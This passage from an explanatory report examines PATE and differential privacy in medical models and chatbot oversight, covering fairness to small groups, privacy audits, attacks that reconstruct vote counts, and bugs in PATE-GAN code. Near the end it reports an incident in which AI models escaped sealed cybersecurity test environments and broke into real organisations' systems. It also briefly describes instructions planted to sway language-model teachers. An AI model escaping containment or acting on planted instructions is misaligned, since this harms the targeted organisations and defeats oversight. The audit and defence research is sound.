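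The test shows that PATE works with ordinary random forests and tabular hospital records, and that a vote adds little privacy loss when most teachers agree. It is poor evidence that PATE can learn to predict readmission, because the student may have missed most of the patients who came back. Those are the patients a regulator would care about, and the appendix gives no separate accuracy for them.

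### Later medical studies

Most later work on private medical models uses DP-SGD. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* collected 74 studies published up to March 2025 and describes PATE only in outline, because few studies used it and they reported too little to compare. These are some of the results it lists, mostly from DP-SGD:

| Task | Measure | No privacy | Weaker privacy | Stricter privacy |
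|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99.1% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

The review concludes that models can stay clinically acceptable at ε ≈ 10. The proof rules out almost nothing at that level, though the review in places calls the privacy strong. At stricter settings, where the guarantee starts to be meaningful, accuracy drops noticeably on all five tasks, and the review finds the worst losses in small or varied datasets.

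The review wrongly warns in its discussion that repeated queries to a finished private model use up the privacy budget. Its theory section correctly treats such predictions as post-processing.

Two later studies use teachers and students, but neither has a formal privacy guarantee. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* (2024), Kehl, Jee and colleagues wanted a model that could read cancer records at any hospital. They trained two teachers to recognise outcomes such as whether a cancer had grown or spread, one using imaging reports from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and the other using its oncologists' notes. The teachers then labelled documents from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records that approved researchers can download, and the students learned from those labels. For every outcome, the students had AUCs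 above 0.90 both at Dana-Farber and at a second hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering.

The private records helped. When Llama-3-70B, a general language model, labeled the documents instead, the student model that read oncologists' notes had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting whether the patient had cancer at all, no better than guessing.

Kehl and colleagues used one teacher for each type of document and added no noise. Each student learned from its teacher's raw scores, so one patient's notes could influence every label. The team also tuned the students on private records, and a formal privacy analysis would have to account for that tuning.

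To test for leaks, the researchers deliberately overtrained a teacher on 100 notes, then built an attack that guessed whether a note was among them. The attack's AUC was 0.71 against the teacher. Against a student, it was 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. However, this student had failed to learn anything from the overtrained teacher and gave nearly the same output for every note. A model that ignores its input can't leak much, so the test provides little evidence about leaks from the students that worked.

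Kehl and colleagues suggest PATE as an extension, with several cancer centres each training a teacher. A single centre would struggle to use PATE alone. Dana-Farber's training set of imaging reports covered about 2,570 patients, so 250 teachers would get about ten patients each. The teachers would also have to label fewer documents. In one comparison the students learned from 20,000 documents, and labelling that many for a single outcome at σ = 40 would give a fixed ε of about 36.

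The other study, *Private Ensembles, Public Confidence* (Vlasiu and Frincu, 2026), describes an autism-screening system. Vlasiu and Frincu call its first stage "PATE-style", and its teachers learn from 900 completed ten-question forms. They found that noise on yes-or-no votes reduced accuracy too much, so they replaced the noisy count with a mechanism based on RSA, an encryption method. Encryption can hide the individual votes during counting, but the winning label can still depend on one child's record. The paper gives no ε and refers to a "placeholder privacy setting".

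The system's 100% accuracy is no more informative, because the public dataset doesn't explain how its autism labels were assigned. If they came from the form's total score, a model could reproduce them perfectly without detecting autism. Accuracy fell to 97.2% when the researchers altered the answers at random. Vlasiu and Frincu call the work a "highly preliminary proof-of-concept". They also acknowledge that the second stage gives weaker privacy, because it sends a written summary of each child's answers to an outside company's language model.

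Of these three teacher-student studies, only the diabetes test has a differential privacy guarantee. To check for such a guarantee, a regulator needs to see the noise scale, the number of answers, ε and δ, because neither the word "PATE" nor the use of a student implies one. But more than a third of the review's studies that used methods other than DP-SGD left out essential details such as ε and δ or the accounting method.

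### Why the noise hurts some patients more

All the accuracy figures so far are averages over patients. Suppose a hospital splits 50,000 patients among 250 teachers, and 500 of the patients belong to a small group with different warning signs from everyone else. Each teacher trains on two members of the group on average, and about 34 teachers train on none. Some teachers will learn a little about the group and others will apply the majority's pattern, so their votes on these patients will split.

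Noise almost never changes a lopsided vote, but at σ = 40 it reverses a vote of 150 to 100 about 19% of the time. If the group's profiles typically get votes that close, and the larger side is right for 70% of them, only 62% of the group's released labels will be right, while the hospital's other patients lose almost no accuracy. The group loses about 8 points rather than 19 because noise also corrects some wrong votes.

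The teachers might instead agree on the wrong answer for the group. The noise then does no further harm, but the group still gets the wrong answer.

*A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) identifies which parts of PATE produce unequal losses across groups. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) adds a bound on the gap between groups. Both papers compare two student models that learn from the same teachers and public inputs, one with noise in the teachers' votes and one without. A group's excess risk is how much the noise raises its error. The 2023 paper measures unfairness as the largest difference in excess risk between any two groups.

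This measure can disagree with a plain comparison of accuracy. If noise lowers one group's accuracy from 90% to 70% and another's from 80% to 70%, the groups end up equal, but the measure counts the result as unfair because the first group lost twice as much. Because both students have the same teachers, the measure also omits any accuracy a group loses when the hospital splits its records into sets too small to learn from. The total loss of accuracy from PATE for a small group could therefore be larger than these papers report.

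Their main theorem limits the gap between groups by two things. One is how far the noise moves the student's parameters, and the other is how strongly the most sensitive group's error responds to such a move. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, a second theorem limits the move itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{m\alpha} \sum_{x} p_x \,\|x\|$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ and $\theta^*$ are the student's parameters with and without noise, and m is the number of public inputs. The probability that noise changes the label of input x is $p_x$, and $\|x\|$ is the input's norm, which is large when its values are far from average. The strength of regularization, which penalizes large parameters during the student's training, is α.

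These are upper limits, so they show what could widen the gap but don't prove that a gap exists. The proofs also assume a simpler training problem than a neural network's. The experiments, which used neural networks, therefore matter more than usual here.

### What the experiments found

Tran and Fioretto used five datasets: income, bank marketing, credit-card default, Parkinson's symptoms and photographs of faces. They compared groups by race, age or sex, depending on the dataset. They gave 75% of the data to the teachers, trained the student on 200 public examples, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Many of the tests used 150 teachers and σ = 50. At that σ, 200 answers have a fixed ε of about 2.0 for δ = 0.00001. They reported the group results in plots, without a table of values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

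Only the Parkinson's dataset is medical. The task was to predict whether a patient's symptom score was above the median, and the groups were women and men. The description matches a public collection of 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people. If the dataset is that collection, a random split would spread each person's recordings over many teachers, and the privacy guarantee at the stated ε would cover a single recording rather than a patient.

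Using more teachers narrowed the gap between groups. Noise can reverse even a unanimous vote. At σ = 50 with two labels, this happens 39% of the time with 20 teachers, 1.7% with 150 and 0.02% with 250. Reversals are much more common when teachers disagree; with 150 teachers, noise reverses a vote of 90 to 60 34% of the time. On the credit-card data, larger ensembles brought the noisy student closer to the noiseless one, reduced the difference in excess risk and raised accuracy. Very large ensembles lost accuracy, which the researchers attribute to each teacher having too little data.

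A small group is likely to reach that point first. If the hospital with 50,000 patients increased its teachers from 250 to 500, each would train on the records of one group member on average, and 37% of the teachers would train on none. The noise would matter less, but the votes could get worse, and the excess-risk measure wouldn't capture that.

Stronger regularization also narrowed the gap on the credit-card data. It stops the student from fitting each label closely, so a few reversed labels do less damage. But it also lowered the student's accuracy, and past some point a regulator would be making the groups more equal by making the benchmark worse for everyone.

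On every dataset, inputs close to the decision boundary, the line where a model switches from one label to the other, were more likely to have their labels reversed and had higher excess risk. The researchers scored closeness as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities that a model gives the labels. With two labels, the score is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. A large group can therefore lose more accuracy than a small one if its members' cases are harder to classify. Women, for example, are a large group whose heart-attack symptoms often differ from men's.

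Inputs with large norms also had higher excess risk. Some of these inputs come from patients with extreme test results, but rescaling the data can also give patients in rare groups large norms. The researchers rescaled every column to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a yes-or-no column is true for 1% of patients, those patients get a value of about 10 and everyone else gets about −0.1. In a column that is true for half the patients, the values are 1 and −1. Recording a rare diagnosis in its own column therefore gives the patients who have it a larger norm.

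### Is DP-SGD any fairer?

DP-SGD has the same problem, and it is probably worse. *DP-SGD vs PATE* compared the two methods on MNIST and SVHN with some classes under-represented, and found that both lost extra accuracy on those classes, but PATE lost much less. A later paper with the same main title, on models that generate artificial data, cites evidence that even small imbalances and weak privacy settings can produce unequal losses under DP-SGD.

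A plausible reason for the difference is that DP-SGD shortens long gradients. Patient records that the model predicts poorly tend to have long gradients, so DP-SGD limits how much the model learns from the records where it most needs to improve. PATE's teachers train without this limit. However, the evidence comes from images of digits and may not carry over to patient records.

The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which training a tweet sentiment model privately reduced accuracy more for African-American users than for the majority. It also reports a theorem about equal opportunity, which for a yes-or-no prediction means that the model catches the same share of true cases in every group. According to the theorem, no classifier can satisfy equal opportunity exactly, have differential privacy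 with δ = 0, and still outperform one that always gives the same answer. The survey notes that approximate equality is achievable. The theorem also does not cover PATE with Gaussian noise, which needs a δ above zero.

Only five of the 74 studies in the 2026 review explicitly examined fairness between groups, mostly by age and sex. One, on speech disorders, found that privacy reduced accuracy more for some age groups than others. Another, on medical images from several institutions, found no link between a group's size and its loss of accuracy. Difficult diagnoses and rare conditions lost the most accuracy. Fairness stayed stable at ε of 5 to 10, and some under-represented groups did better with stronger privacy. This fits Tran and Fioretto's finding that a group's closeness to the decision boundary matters as well as its size. But these studies used DP-SGD rather than teacher votes, and the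 stable results came at values of ε that give patients a very weak privacy guarantee.

A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that the smallest group loses the most accuracy, or that checking age and sex separately is enough. The review found that almost nobody had looked at combinations, such as older women.

### Releasing more than the winning label

Tran and Fioretto's remedy is to release soft labels. The data holder releases the noisy count for every label rather than only the winning label, and the student weights each label in proportion to its count. Suppose 250 teachers split 126 to 124 over a patient. An ordinary label is close to a coin toss, yet the student is trained on it as if it were certain. A soft label at σ = 40 shows that about half the teachers chose each answer, give or take 16 percentage points.

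In the experiments, soft labels reduced the difference in excess risk between groups, and the student model was about as accurate as before, or more accurate. Soft labels also don't require the hospital to know each patient's group, which helps when it hasn't recorded ethnicity or isn't allowed to use it.

Tran and Fioretto say that soft labels have the same privacy loss as ordinary labels. This is true of the bound that doesn't depend on how the teachers vote, because an ordinary label is the class with the largest of the same noisy counts. But when the teachers agree, a bound that takes their votes into account can be much lower for ordinary labels. Soft labels don't get this reduction, because it requires a nearly certain outcome and an exact noisy count is never nearly certain. For a thousand votes of 230 to 20, ε is about 0.66 with ordinary labels and 5.99 with soft ones. The counts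 also give an attacker more information, for instance for guessing whether a record belongs to a minority group.

Papernot and colleagues rejected full vote shares in 2016 based on average accuracy, so their result doesn't settle whether these soft labels are worth using for patients whose votes are close. A hospital that already plans to count a fixed privacy loss for every query, perhaps because a regulator can verify it, gives up no reduction in counted loss by switching to soft labels.

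Noise can push a small count below zero, and the hospital should be careful about replacing negative counts with zero. Fioretto and colleagues warn that this kind of correction introduces bias. At σ = 40, a true count of 10 would come out at about 21 on average, while a count of 240 would stay at 240. The correction would systematically exaggerate the minority answer in lopsided votes.

The consensus threshold works against soft labels because it withholds the close votes, where soft labels are meant to help. Tran and co-authors warn in both papers that skipping queries with low agreement may itself create unfairness. Under the 2018 MNIST settings, a query with 240 votes for the top label passes nearly twice as often as one with 130. At those rates, a group that supplies 10% of the profiles ends up with only 5.5% of the labels if the votes on its profiles are close and the votes on all others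 are lopsided. A hospital that cares about such groups may have to lower or remove the threshold and accept the extra privacy loss from answering more queries.

A hospital could train a separate ensemble for the group, but the group would have to be fairly large. This adds no privacy loss for the other patients if the two sets of records don't overlap. With 5,000 patients in the group, the hospital could train 50 teachers on 100 patients each, but at σ = 40 noise would reverse even their unanimous votes 19% of the time.

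Because the regulator chooses the queries, it can include more profiles from groups it expects to lose accuracy. The student then trains on several similar cases, so a few reversed labels matter less. This uses budget that would otherwise go to common cases, and it won't help if the teachers make the same mistake.

To show the regulator whether a group is still losing accuracy after these remedies, the hospital can test the student internally on patients it kept out of the teachers' training and release a noisy count of correct answers for each group. If no patient is in two groups, the privacy losses from these counts don't accumulate. With 100 test patients in a group, noise with a typical size of one changes the measured accuracy by about one percentage point. The small number of patients causes a larger error, typically four points if the true accuracy is 80%.

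## Testing whether the privacy guarantee holds

Every ε so far has come from a proof, and the guarantee holds only if the hospital's software does what the proof assumes. If a programmer accidentally puts one patient in every slice, or adds noise of the wrong size, the software still reports the same ε and the released labels may look no different. A privacy audit looks for such failures by attacking the system.

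The auditor takes two datasets that differ in one record, runs the whole procedure many times on each, and tries to tell from the output which dataset produced it. Differential privacy limits how well anyone can do this. Suppose an attacker claims to detect the record in a share TPR of the runs that include it (the true positive rate) and in a share FPR of the runs that don't (the false positive rate). The definition requires TPR to be at most e^ε × FPR + δ, so

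$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The attack gives a lower bound on the true ε, while the proof gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, either the proof or the software is wrong.

Suppose the chatbot company claims ε = 1, and its auditor runs the system 1,000 times with a certain user's logs and 1,000 times without them. The attacker correctly detects the logs in 300 runs and raises 50 false alarms. The ratio of detections to false alarms is 6, which gives an ε of 1.8. Some of that could be luck, so the auditor uses cautious estimates of the two rates, about 27% and 6.5%, and gets 1.4. This is still above 1, so the company's claim is almost certainly false.

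A low audit result is much weaker evidence, because the attack may have been poor. The number of runs also limits what an audit can prove. Even an attacker who makes no mistakes in 400 runs of each kind can establish only that ε is at least 4.7, since 400 runs can't rule out an error rate of just under 1%. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, call an audit tight if its estimate is close to the true leakage. A loose audit can pass a system that leaks twice as much as its guarantee allows. They also want audits to take only a run or two and to attack the unmodified system through its normal inputs and outputs. In their review of 45 papers, audits met all three standards only for simple mechanisms, such as adding Gaussian noise to a number.

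### Attacking the teachers' vote

In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) audited PATE and three related methods: CaPC, PromptPATE and Private-kNN. They varied what the attacker could do. In one test, the attacker repeatedly asked the teachers to label the same ordinary record. In another, the attacker planted a mislabelled copy of one query in the private data and repeated that query. In the mildest test, the attacker could plant a record but had to use ordinary queries, like those a student learns from.

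With ordinary queries, PATE's leakage was negligible. PromptPATE leaked much more because each of its teachers is a language model with a single private example in its prompt. Some of the planted examples were instructions, such as "give the same answer to every text", and a single one could change a teacher's vote on many queries. A company that builds teachers from users' chats should expect some chats to contain instructions too. The leakage stays within the stated ε, since one user controls only one vote, but it comes much closer to that limit.

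When the attacker could repeat a query, PATE still leaked the least, CaPC leaked more, and PromptPATE leaked nearly the maximum possible. PATE assigns records to teachers at random, and each teacher in these tests learned from about 250 records, so the attacker can't be sure that one record will change a vote. In CaPC, each institution's data is fixed, so a record's effect is more predictable. A regulator working with a group of hospitals therefore can't assume that patients' data is as safe in practice as PATE's results suggest, even at the same ε.

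The result for ordinary PATE is encouraging but weak. One answer reveals so little that Chadha and colleagues needed about 100 million trials per query, too many to retrain 250 teachers each time. They instead trained a limited number of teachers, estimated how such teachers vote, and simulated the rest. Such a simulation can't detect a bug in a hospital's own code. Annamalai and colleagues list the audit as meeting none of their three standards. Chadha and colleagues also say stronger attacks may exist, although a more elaborate design for planted images worked no better than mislabelling an ordinary image.

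Private-kNN leaked far less than its stated bound, even under the strongest attacks. On text, leakage doubled when the attacker could insert any set of numbers as a record's internal representation, even one that might not match any real text. The remaining gap could mean that the proven bound is too loose or that the attacks were too weak, and the audit can't show which.

Chadha and colleagues give direct evidence that the standard analysis of PATE is too cautious. From the vote counts with and without a record, they calculate the exact probability of each label, and from those probabilities the exact Rényi loss. For 100 answers with two labels, each decided by a vote of 180 to 70, with σ = 40 and δ = 0.00001, the exact method gives ε ≈ 0.93. The 2018 formula that uses the vote counts gives 1.50, and the fixed charge, which ignores them, gives 1.76. Even if every vote were tied, the exact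 ε would be only about 1.4. But the exact figure depends on private votes, and the researchers found no practical way to compute a worst case over all possible votes.

### The overseer's choice of queries

The privacy proof covers worst-case queries, so the guarantee holds whatever an overseer asks. But at ε = 8 the guarantee rules out very little leakage. People are then protected mostly because ordinary queries don't single anyone out, and an overseer can unintentionally ask one that does.

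Suppose the safety team reads a news story about a disturbing chat and submits fifty rewordings of it to see how the teachers vote. If the real chat is in the logs, all fifty queries target the user who wrote it and the one teacher trained on it. An employee who wanted to find out whether a particular person had used the chatbot would do much the same thing. The company can reduce this risk by agreeing on a list of queries in advance and removing near-duplicates, but then the team can't follow up on a surprising answer.

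### Repeated answers reveal the vote counts

Repeating a query also exposes the vote counts, which PATE is supposed to keep secret. The data holder adds fresh noise each time, so the label can vary, and how often each label appears depends on the vote counts. With 250 teachers, two labels and σ = 40, if a chat is labeled "harmful" 97% of the time, the teachers must have voted about 180 to 70 for that label.

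Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, showed that this also works with ten labels. They took 30 sets of votes from the MNIST and SVHN teachers and searched for the vote counts that best explained the answers. Within the privacy budgets of the 2018 experiments, they miscounted an average of 11% of the votes on MNIST and 5% on SVHN.

More noise usually improved Wang and colleagues' estimates. Without noise, every answer is the majority label, so an attacker learns nothing about the size of the majority. At σ = 40, a vote of 230 to 20 produces the minority label about once in 10,000 answers, so a thousand repeats would probably not produce it. At σ = 100, it appears about 7% of the time, and a few hundred repeats are enough for a good estimate. But when they raised σ to 400, their error began to grow again, because extreme noise makes all labels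 almost equally likely.

The paper on the attack argues that a privacy budget doesn't reliably stop it, since some of the most accurate reconstructions had a low privacy loss. This is partly because PATE's data-dependent accounting counts very little loss for lopsided votes, so an attacker can repeat such a query thousands of times. If every answer counted for the same fixed loss, a budget of ε = 1.97 at σ = 40 would allow only about 124 answers in total, and the attacker's estimate would be much rougher.

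None of this breaks the differential privacy guarantee, which protects the records used to train the teachers. One record can change only one vote, and an estimate that miscounts 5% of 250 votes is off by about 12, so it reveals almost nothing about whether a particular patient's record was used. A hospital can even publish noisy vote counts, as it does with soft labels, and still keep its privacy guarantee to those patients.

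The person at risk is the one the query describes. Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers on census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, after deleting the columns on education. About 1% of the people held a PhD. The teachers tended to disagree about PhD holders, perhaps because each teacher had seen so few. The researchers therefore guessed that anyone with a consensus below 75% had a PhD. On a test set with equal numbers of PhD holders and others, 75% of the people they picked out had one.

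The 75% precision was measured on a balanced set and would be far lower in the general population. The rule flags PhD holders three times as often as other people, so if only 1% of people have a PhD, about 3% of those it flags will have one. The signal is more dangerous when the attacker has already narrowed down the candidates, or when the trait is something like a rare illness, where even a threefold increase in suspicion could do harm.

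This risk arises when queries describe real people, as in CaPC, and not when an overseer uses only invented profiles. Someone who had an ordinary record of a patient could learn from the split in the votes that the case was unusual.

Chadha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both suggest defending against repeated queries by saving each answer and returning it whenever the same query comes back. This stops exact repetition, but an attacker can get around it by changing a word or a pixel that doesn't affect the teachers' votes. It also fails if encryption hides the queries from whoever would have to compare them. A student model avoids the problem better than a live voting service if its list of queries has few near-duplicates, because each query gets one noisy label and then the voting stops.

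### Six faulty versions of PATE-GAN

The best evidence that software can break a privacy guarantee comes from PATE-GAN, which generates artificial records. Ganev and colleagues found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs in its six public implementations, and could not reproduce its published accuracy. The table shows the main privacy errors.

| Implementation | Splitting the records | Noise and accounting | Released without noise |
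|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, 2019 | No teachers; one model saw everything | Wrong operator in the noise formula; no running total of ε | Column ranges, share of each label |
| Original team's update, 2021 | Every teacher got the same slice | Noise scale upside down | Column ranges |
| Synthcity | Every teacher eventually saw all the data | Indexing error made ε much too low | Column ranges |
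| Alan Turing Institute | No teachers; one model saw everything | Multiplied where it should have divided; no running total of ε | – |
| Borealis AI | Correct | Missing logarithm made ε much too high | Column ranges |
| SmartNoise | Correct | Missing logarithm made ε much too high | – |

Some of these errors are small but have large effects. The 2021 update set the noise scale to λ instead of 1/λ. At the audit's setting of λ = 0.001, the software added noise of about a thousandth of a vote instead of a thousand votes.

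To measure the leakage, Ganev and colleagues set each implementation to ε = 1 and generated artificial data 1,000 times with a target record and 1,000 times without it. The attacker saw only the artificial data. The researchers ran this test on an extreme case, with four identical records and one very different target, and on real medical records of 858 patients. All six implementations leaked far more than ε = 1 allows in both cases. The true leakage may have been higher, because the test couldn't measure an ε above about 4.7.

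The result for SmartNoise is puzzling, because its one known error overstates ε and should make it stop early. Ganev and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in the PATE-GAN paper, whose privacy analysis omits a condition that PATE's proof requires. The leak may also have come from outside the vote. With at most five teachers and noise of 1,000 votes, the labels were almost random, so they could hardly have revealed anyone. The leak more likely came through the ranges used to rescale the data, at least in the extreme case, where the target lay outside the range of the other records.

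One of the leaks may also explain PATE-GAN's published accuracy. The 2019 code copied the exact share of each label from the private data. When the researchers allowed this, the average shortfall from the published results shrank from 25% to 3%. On a set of credit-card transactions in which 0.17% were fraudulent, the AUC rose from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.88. An overseer comparing private methods should be wary of one that does surprisingly well on rare cases.

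The researchers reported the bugs in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them. Synthcity and SmartNoise were each getting more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Looking inside the software

Later work suggests that PATE-GAN wasn't an isolated case. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation they tested, so the real number is probably higher.

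Their method avoids millions of trials by checking the values inside the program. They run it on one dataset and record every value that enters or leaves a step that adds noise. Then they run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and force each noisy step to return the same output as before. Everything the program computes from those outputs should then be identical in both runs. If a setting or the number of steps differs, for example, private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it. They also check that the values entering each noisy step differ between the runs by no more than the noise was meant to hide. In one of their examples, a program doubles a count before adding noise but calculates the noise for the original count. One extra record then changes the doubled count by two instead of one, and the test identifies the line of code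 with the error.

A hospital could test PATE by training its teachers twice, with and without one invented patient. Only one teacher should change, and no vote count should differ by more than one. This would expose an error like those in Synthcity, where one record could influence every teacher. Passing the test would not prove that the privacy guarantee holds, because a bug may appear only with other records or settings.

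An auditor has less to check with PATE than with DP-SGD. The teachers can be any models trained in any way, so the auditor can concentrate on the slices, the vote, the noise, the accounting and anything the teachers share. With DP-SGD, even the way the program picks its batches affects the guarantee. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, many programs shuffle the records into batches but calculate ε as if they had drawn each batch independently, so the true ε can be up to four times the stated one.

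### What a regulator should ask for

A regulator that receives only "ε = 1" can't tell a sound system from one like the 2021 PATE-GAN update. It should ask for the code that splits the records, counts the votes and adds the noise, along with the results of a test like that of Cebere and colleagues. If the hospital can't share its code, it could prove cryptographically, without revealing any records, that it ran a stated algorithm. But this proof doesn't show that the algorithm is private, so somebody still has to check the mathematics.

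The hospital should also list everything it released or used without noise, including details that look harmless, such as column ranges and label shares. Four of the six PATE-GAN programs leaked the ranges, and one also leaked the shares. A log of every query and who submitted it, including repeats and the regulator's own queries, would show whether anyone had been probing for a particular person.

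If the hospital has run an attack on its system, the regulator needs to know the number of runs, the highest ε the test could have detected, and which records the attacker looked for. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend planting both bizarre records, which are easiest to detect, and realistic ones, which are better evidence of the danger to real people. If the guarantee covers a whole patient, the planted patient should have the maximum number of rows the hospital allows per patient. Ponomareva and colleagues also warn against judging an attack by its average success, because a system can protect nearly everyone and still expose a few people with near certainty.

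The regulator could run a simple test itself. It would invent 400 patients, toss a coin for each, and give the hospital only those that came up heads to add to its records. After the release, it would guess which ones the hospital had received. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, it should get at most about 73% right on average, so a score above 77% would be strong evidence against the claim. Annamalai and colleagues describe several audits that also need only a single run, but their results are still loose for complex systems. A score of 55% would therefore be little evidence that the claim is true. Still, the test takes little effort and could catch a system that leaks as badly as the PATE-GAN programs did.

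## What the overseer can no longer find or check

The inequality that lets an auditor catch a leaking system also limits what an honest overseer can find. Say the safety team wants to know whether one particular user got the chatbot's help in making a poison. It picks some rule for raising an alarm, based on everything the company has released. Its detection rate is the auditor's true positive rate and its false-alarm rate is the auditor's false positive rate, so the same limit applies:

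$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta$$

If the team accepts false alarms 1% of the time and δ is negligible, it can detect the user at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 2.04, the figure for the 2016 MNIST student, the limit is 7.7%.

A cleverer test can't get around this. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a procedure is differentially private exactly when every possible test obeys this inequality and a second one:

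$$\text{false-alarm rate} + e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{missed-detection rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

The second inequality matters only at high ε. The table gives the limit that the two set together, at 1% false alarms.

| ε | One record | Three related records in different slices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 2.04 | 7.7% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.6 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

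When ε is about 4.6 or higher, the guarantee no longer prevents detection. But Chadha and colleagues found negligible leakage with ordinary queries, which suggests that a real overseer would usually do much worse than the guarantee allows.

An alarm that goes off is also weak evidence. If the team thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user had got such help, an alarm at ε = 1 could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000.

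Several related records are easier to find than one, because a guarantee of ε for one record becomes 3ε for three, but only if the records can sway different teachers. Keeping each user's logs together is good practice for privacy, but it means that a user who spends months planning an attack over 400 chats has all of them in one slice. The limit for the whole history is then the same 2.7% as for a single remark, so the persistent offender is just as well hidden.

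The definition applies no matter who runs the test or why. The hospital's labels can't reveal to an insurer that a certain patient was treated for addiction, so they also can't reveal to a regulator that a certain patient died after the risk model gave her a low score.

### Twenty users and 250 teachers

The way PATE counts votes hides a harm even when it has reached twenty people. The privacy guarantee alone would not hide it, because a guarantee of ε = 1 for each user weakens to ε = 20 for a group of twenty, which is too weak to rule anything out.

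Suppose the company has a million users, with 4,000 in each teacher's slice, and the chatbot has talked twenty of them into stopping their medication. Random assignment spreads the twenty users across about 19 teachers, and at most 20. In the best case, 20 teachers have one example each, and one is enough to learn the pattern. The safety team submits a public chat of the same kind, and the teachers vote 230 to 20 for "harmless" before noise is added. With noise at σ = 40, "harmful" wins about once in 10,000 votes. Submitting 1,000 such chats would give the team about a 10% chance of getting even one correct label, and the wrong labels would teach the student that these chats are fine. A consensus threshold rarely helps, since 230 votes out of 250 is a strong consensus.

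Removing the noise would make this slightly worse, because the majority would win every time. Using fewer teachers wouldn't work either. With ten teachers, the twenty users' data would reach nearly all of them, but at σ = 40 the noise would overturn even a unanimous vote 43% of the time.

"Harmful" gets half the votes only if 125 teachers choose it. If a teacher can learn to do so from one example, this takes about 173 affected users. If a teacher needs five examples, it takes about 1,170. Even five is optimistic, since each teacher learns from 4,000 users' logs.

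PATE can still catch common harms. If 5,000 users have met the same scam, each teacher has about twenty examples and practically none has fewer than five, so the teachers will mostly agree and the student can learn the scam from a modest number of labels. PATE can also catch a rare harm that resembles a common one, since a teacher trained on fake lotteries may recognise a fake charity. It misses harms that are both rare and unlike those the teachers have learned to recognise, and a safety team has few other ways to learn about them.

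Differential privacy itself still allows an overseer to detect small numbers of cases by counting them. The company could search its logs for users whom the chatbot told to stop their medication, and release the count with Laplace noise at a scale of 1, which gives ε = 1. If the team raises an alarm whenever the noisy count is above 3.9, it has a 1% chance of a false alarm. It detects a single case 2.7% of the time, which is the most that ε = 1 allows at that false alarm rate. It detects three cases 20% of the time and ten cases 99.9% of the time. A count adds up scattered cases that a vote would discard unless most teachers had seen one. But somebody has to know what to count, and nobody does yet when a harm is new.

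Important cases can be very rare. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic could examine the runs directly because they were tests, not users' records. If Anthropic had split the runs at random among 250 teachers, at most six teachers would have received a run with a break-in, and a noisy vote of 244 to 6 would have come out as "harmful" less than once in 70,000 times.

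### Labels without evidence

An overseer that gets a label from PATE can't check the evidence behind it. Suppose the regulator reports that a risk model scores a certain kind of patient too low, and the model's maker disputes it. In an ordinary inspection, the regulator would pull the charts of similar patients and show what happened to them. With PATE, it has only the label "high risk". It doesn't know whether the teachers split 240 to 10 or 130 to 120, or whether the noise reversed the result. Repeating the query could reveal the size of the majority, but not whether the majority was right.

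The company may suspend a user's account because the student model flagged a chat. If the user appeals, the safety team can show them the labeled public chats that the student learned from. But it can't explain why the teachers chose those labels, so it can't show the user that the rule the student learned is sensible.

Errors in the records are harder still to catch. If a hospital logs every transfer to a hospice as a recovery, all its teacher models will learn to predict that dying patients do well, and because the models agree, their votes won't reveal the mistake. An inspector reading twenty charts might spot it in an afternoon. The hospital could have its own staff check 500 charts and release a noisy count of the mistakes, which would reveal little about any one patient, but it would have to suspect a problem first.

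An investigator would normally resolve such doubts by asking follow-up questions, but PATE limits how many can be answered. With a privacy budget of ε = 2 at δ = 0.00001 and noise of σ = 40, counting a fixed privacy loss for each answer allows 128 answers. A regulator that uses 100 on its first list of profiles has 28 left for follow-up. Starting a new budget each January would allow more questions, but a patient whose records stay in the data for ten years would then have a total ε of about 6.9. Better accounting can't remove this problem. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how fast losses can build up when only the ε and δ of each answer are known, and showed that some procedures lose privacy that fast.

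If the hospital instead calculates its privacy loss from the actual votes, it can't publish the exact running total. The regulator then can't tell whether the hospital stopped answering because the privacy budget had run out or because the questions had become awkward.

### Laws that ask for particular cases
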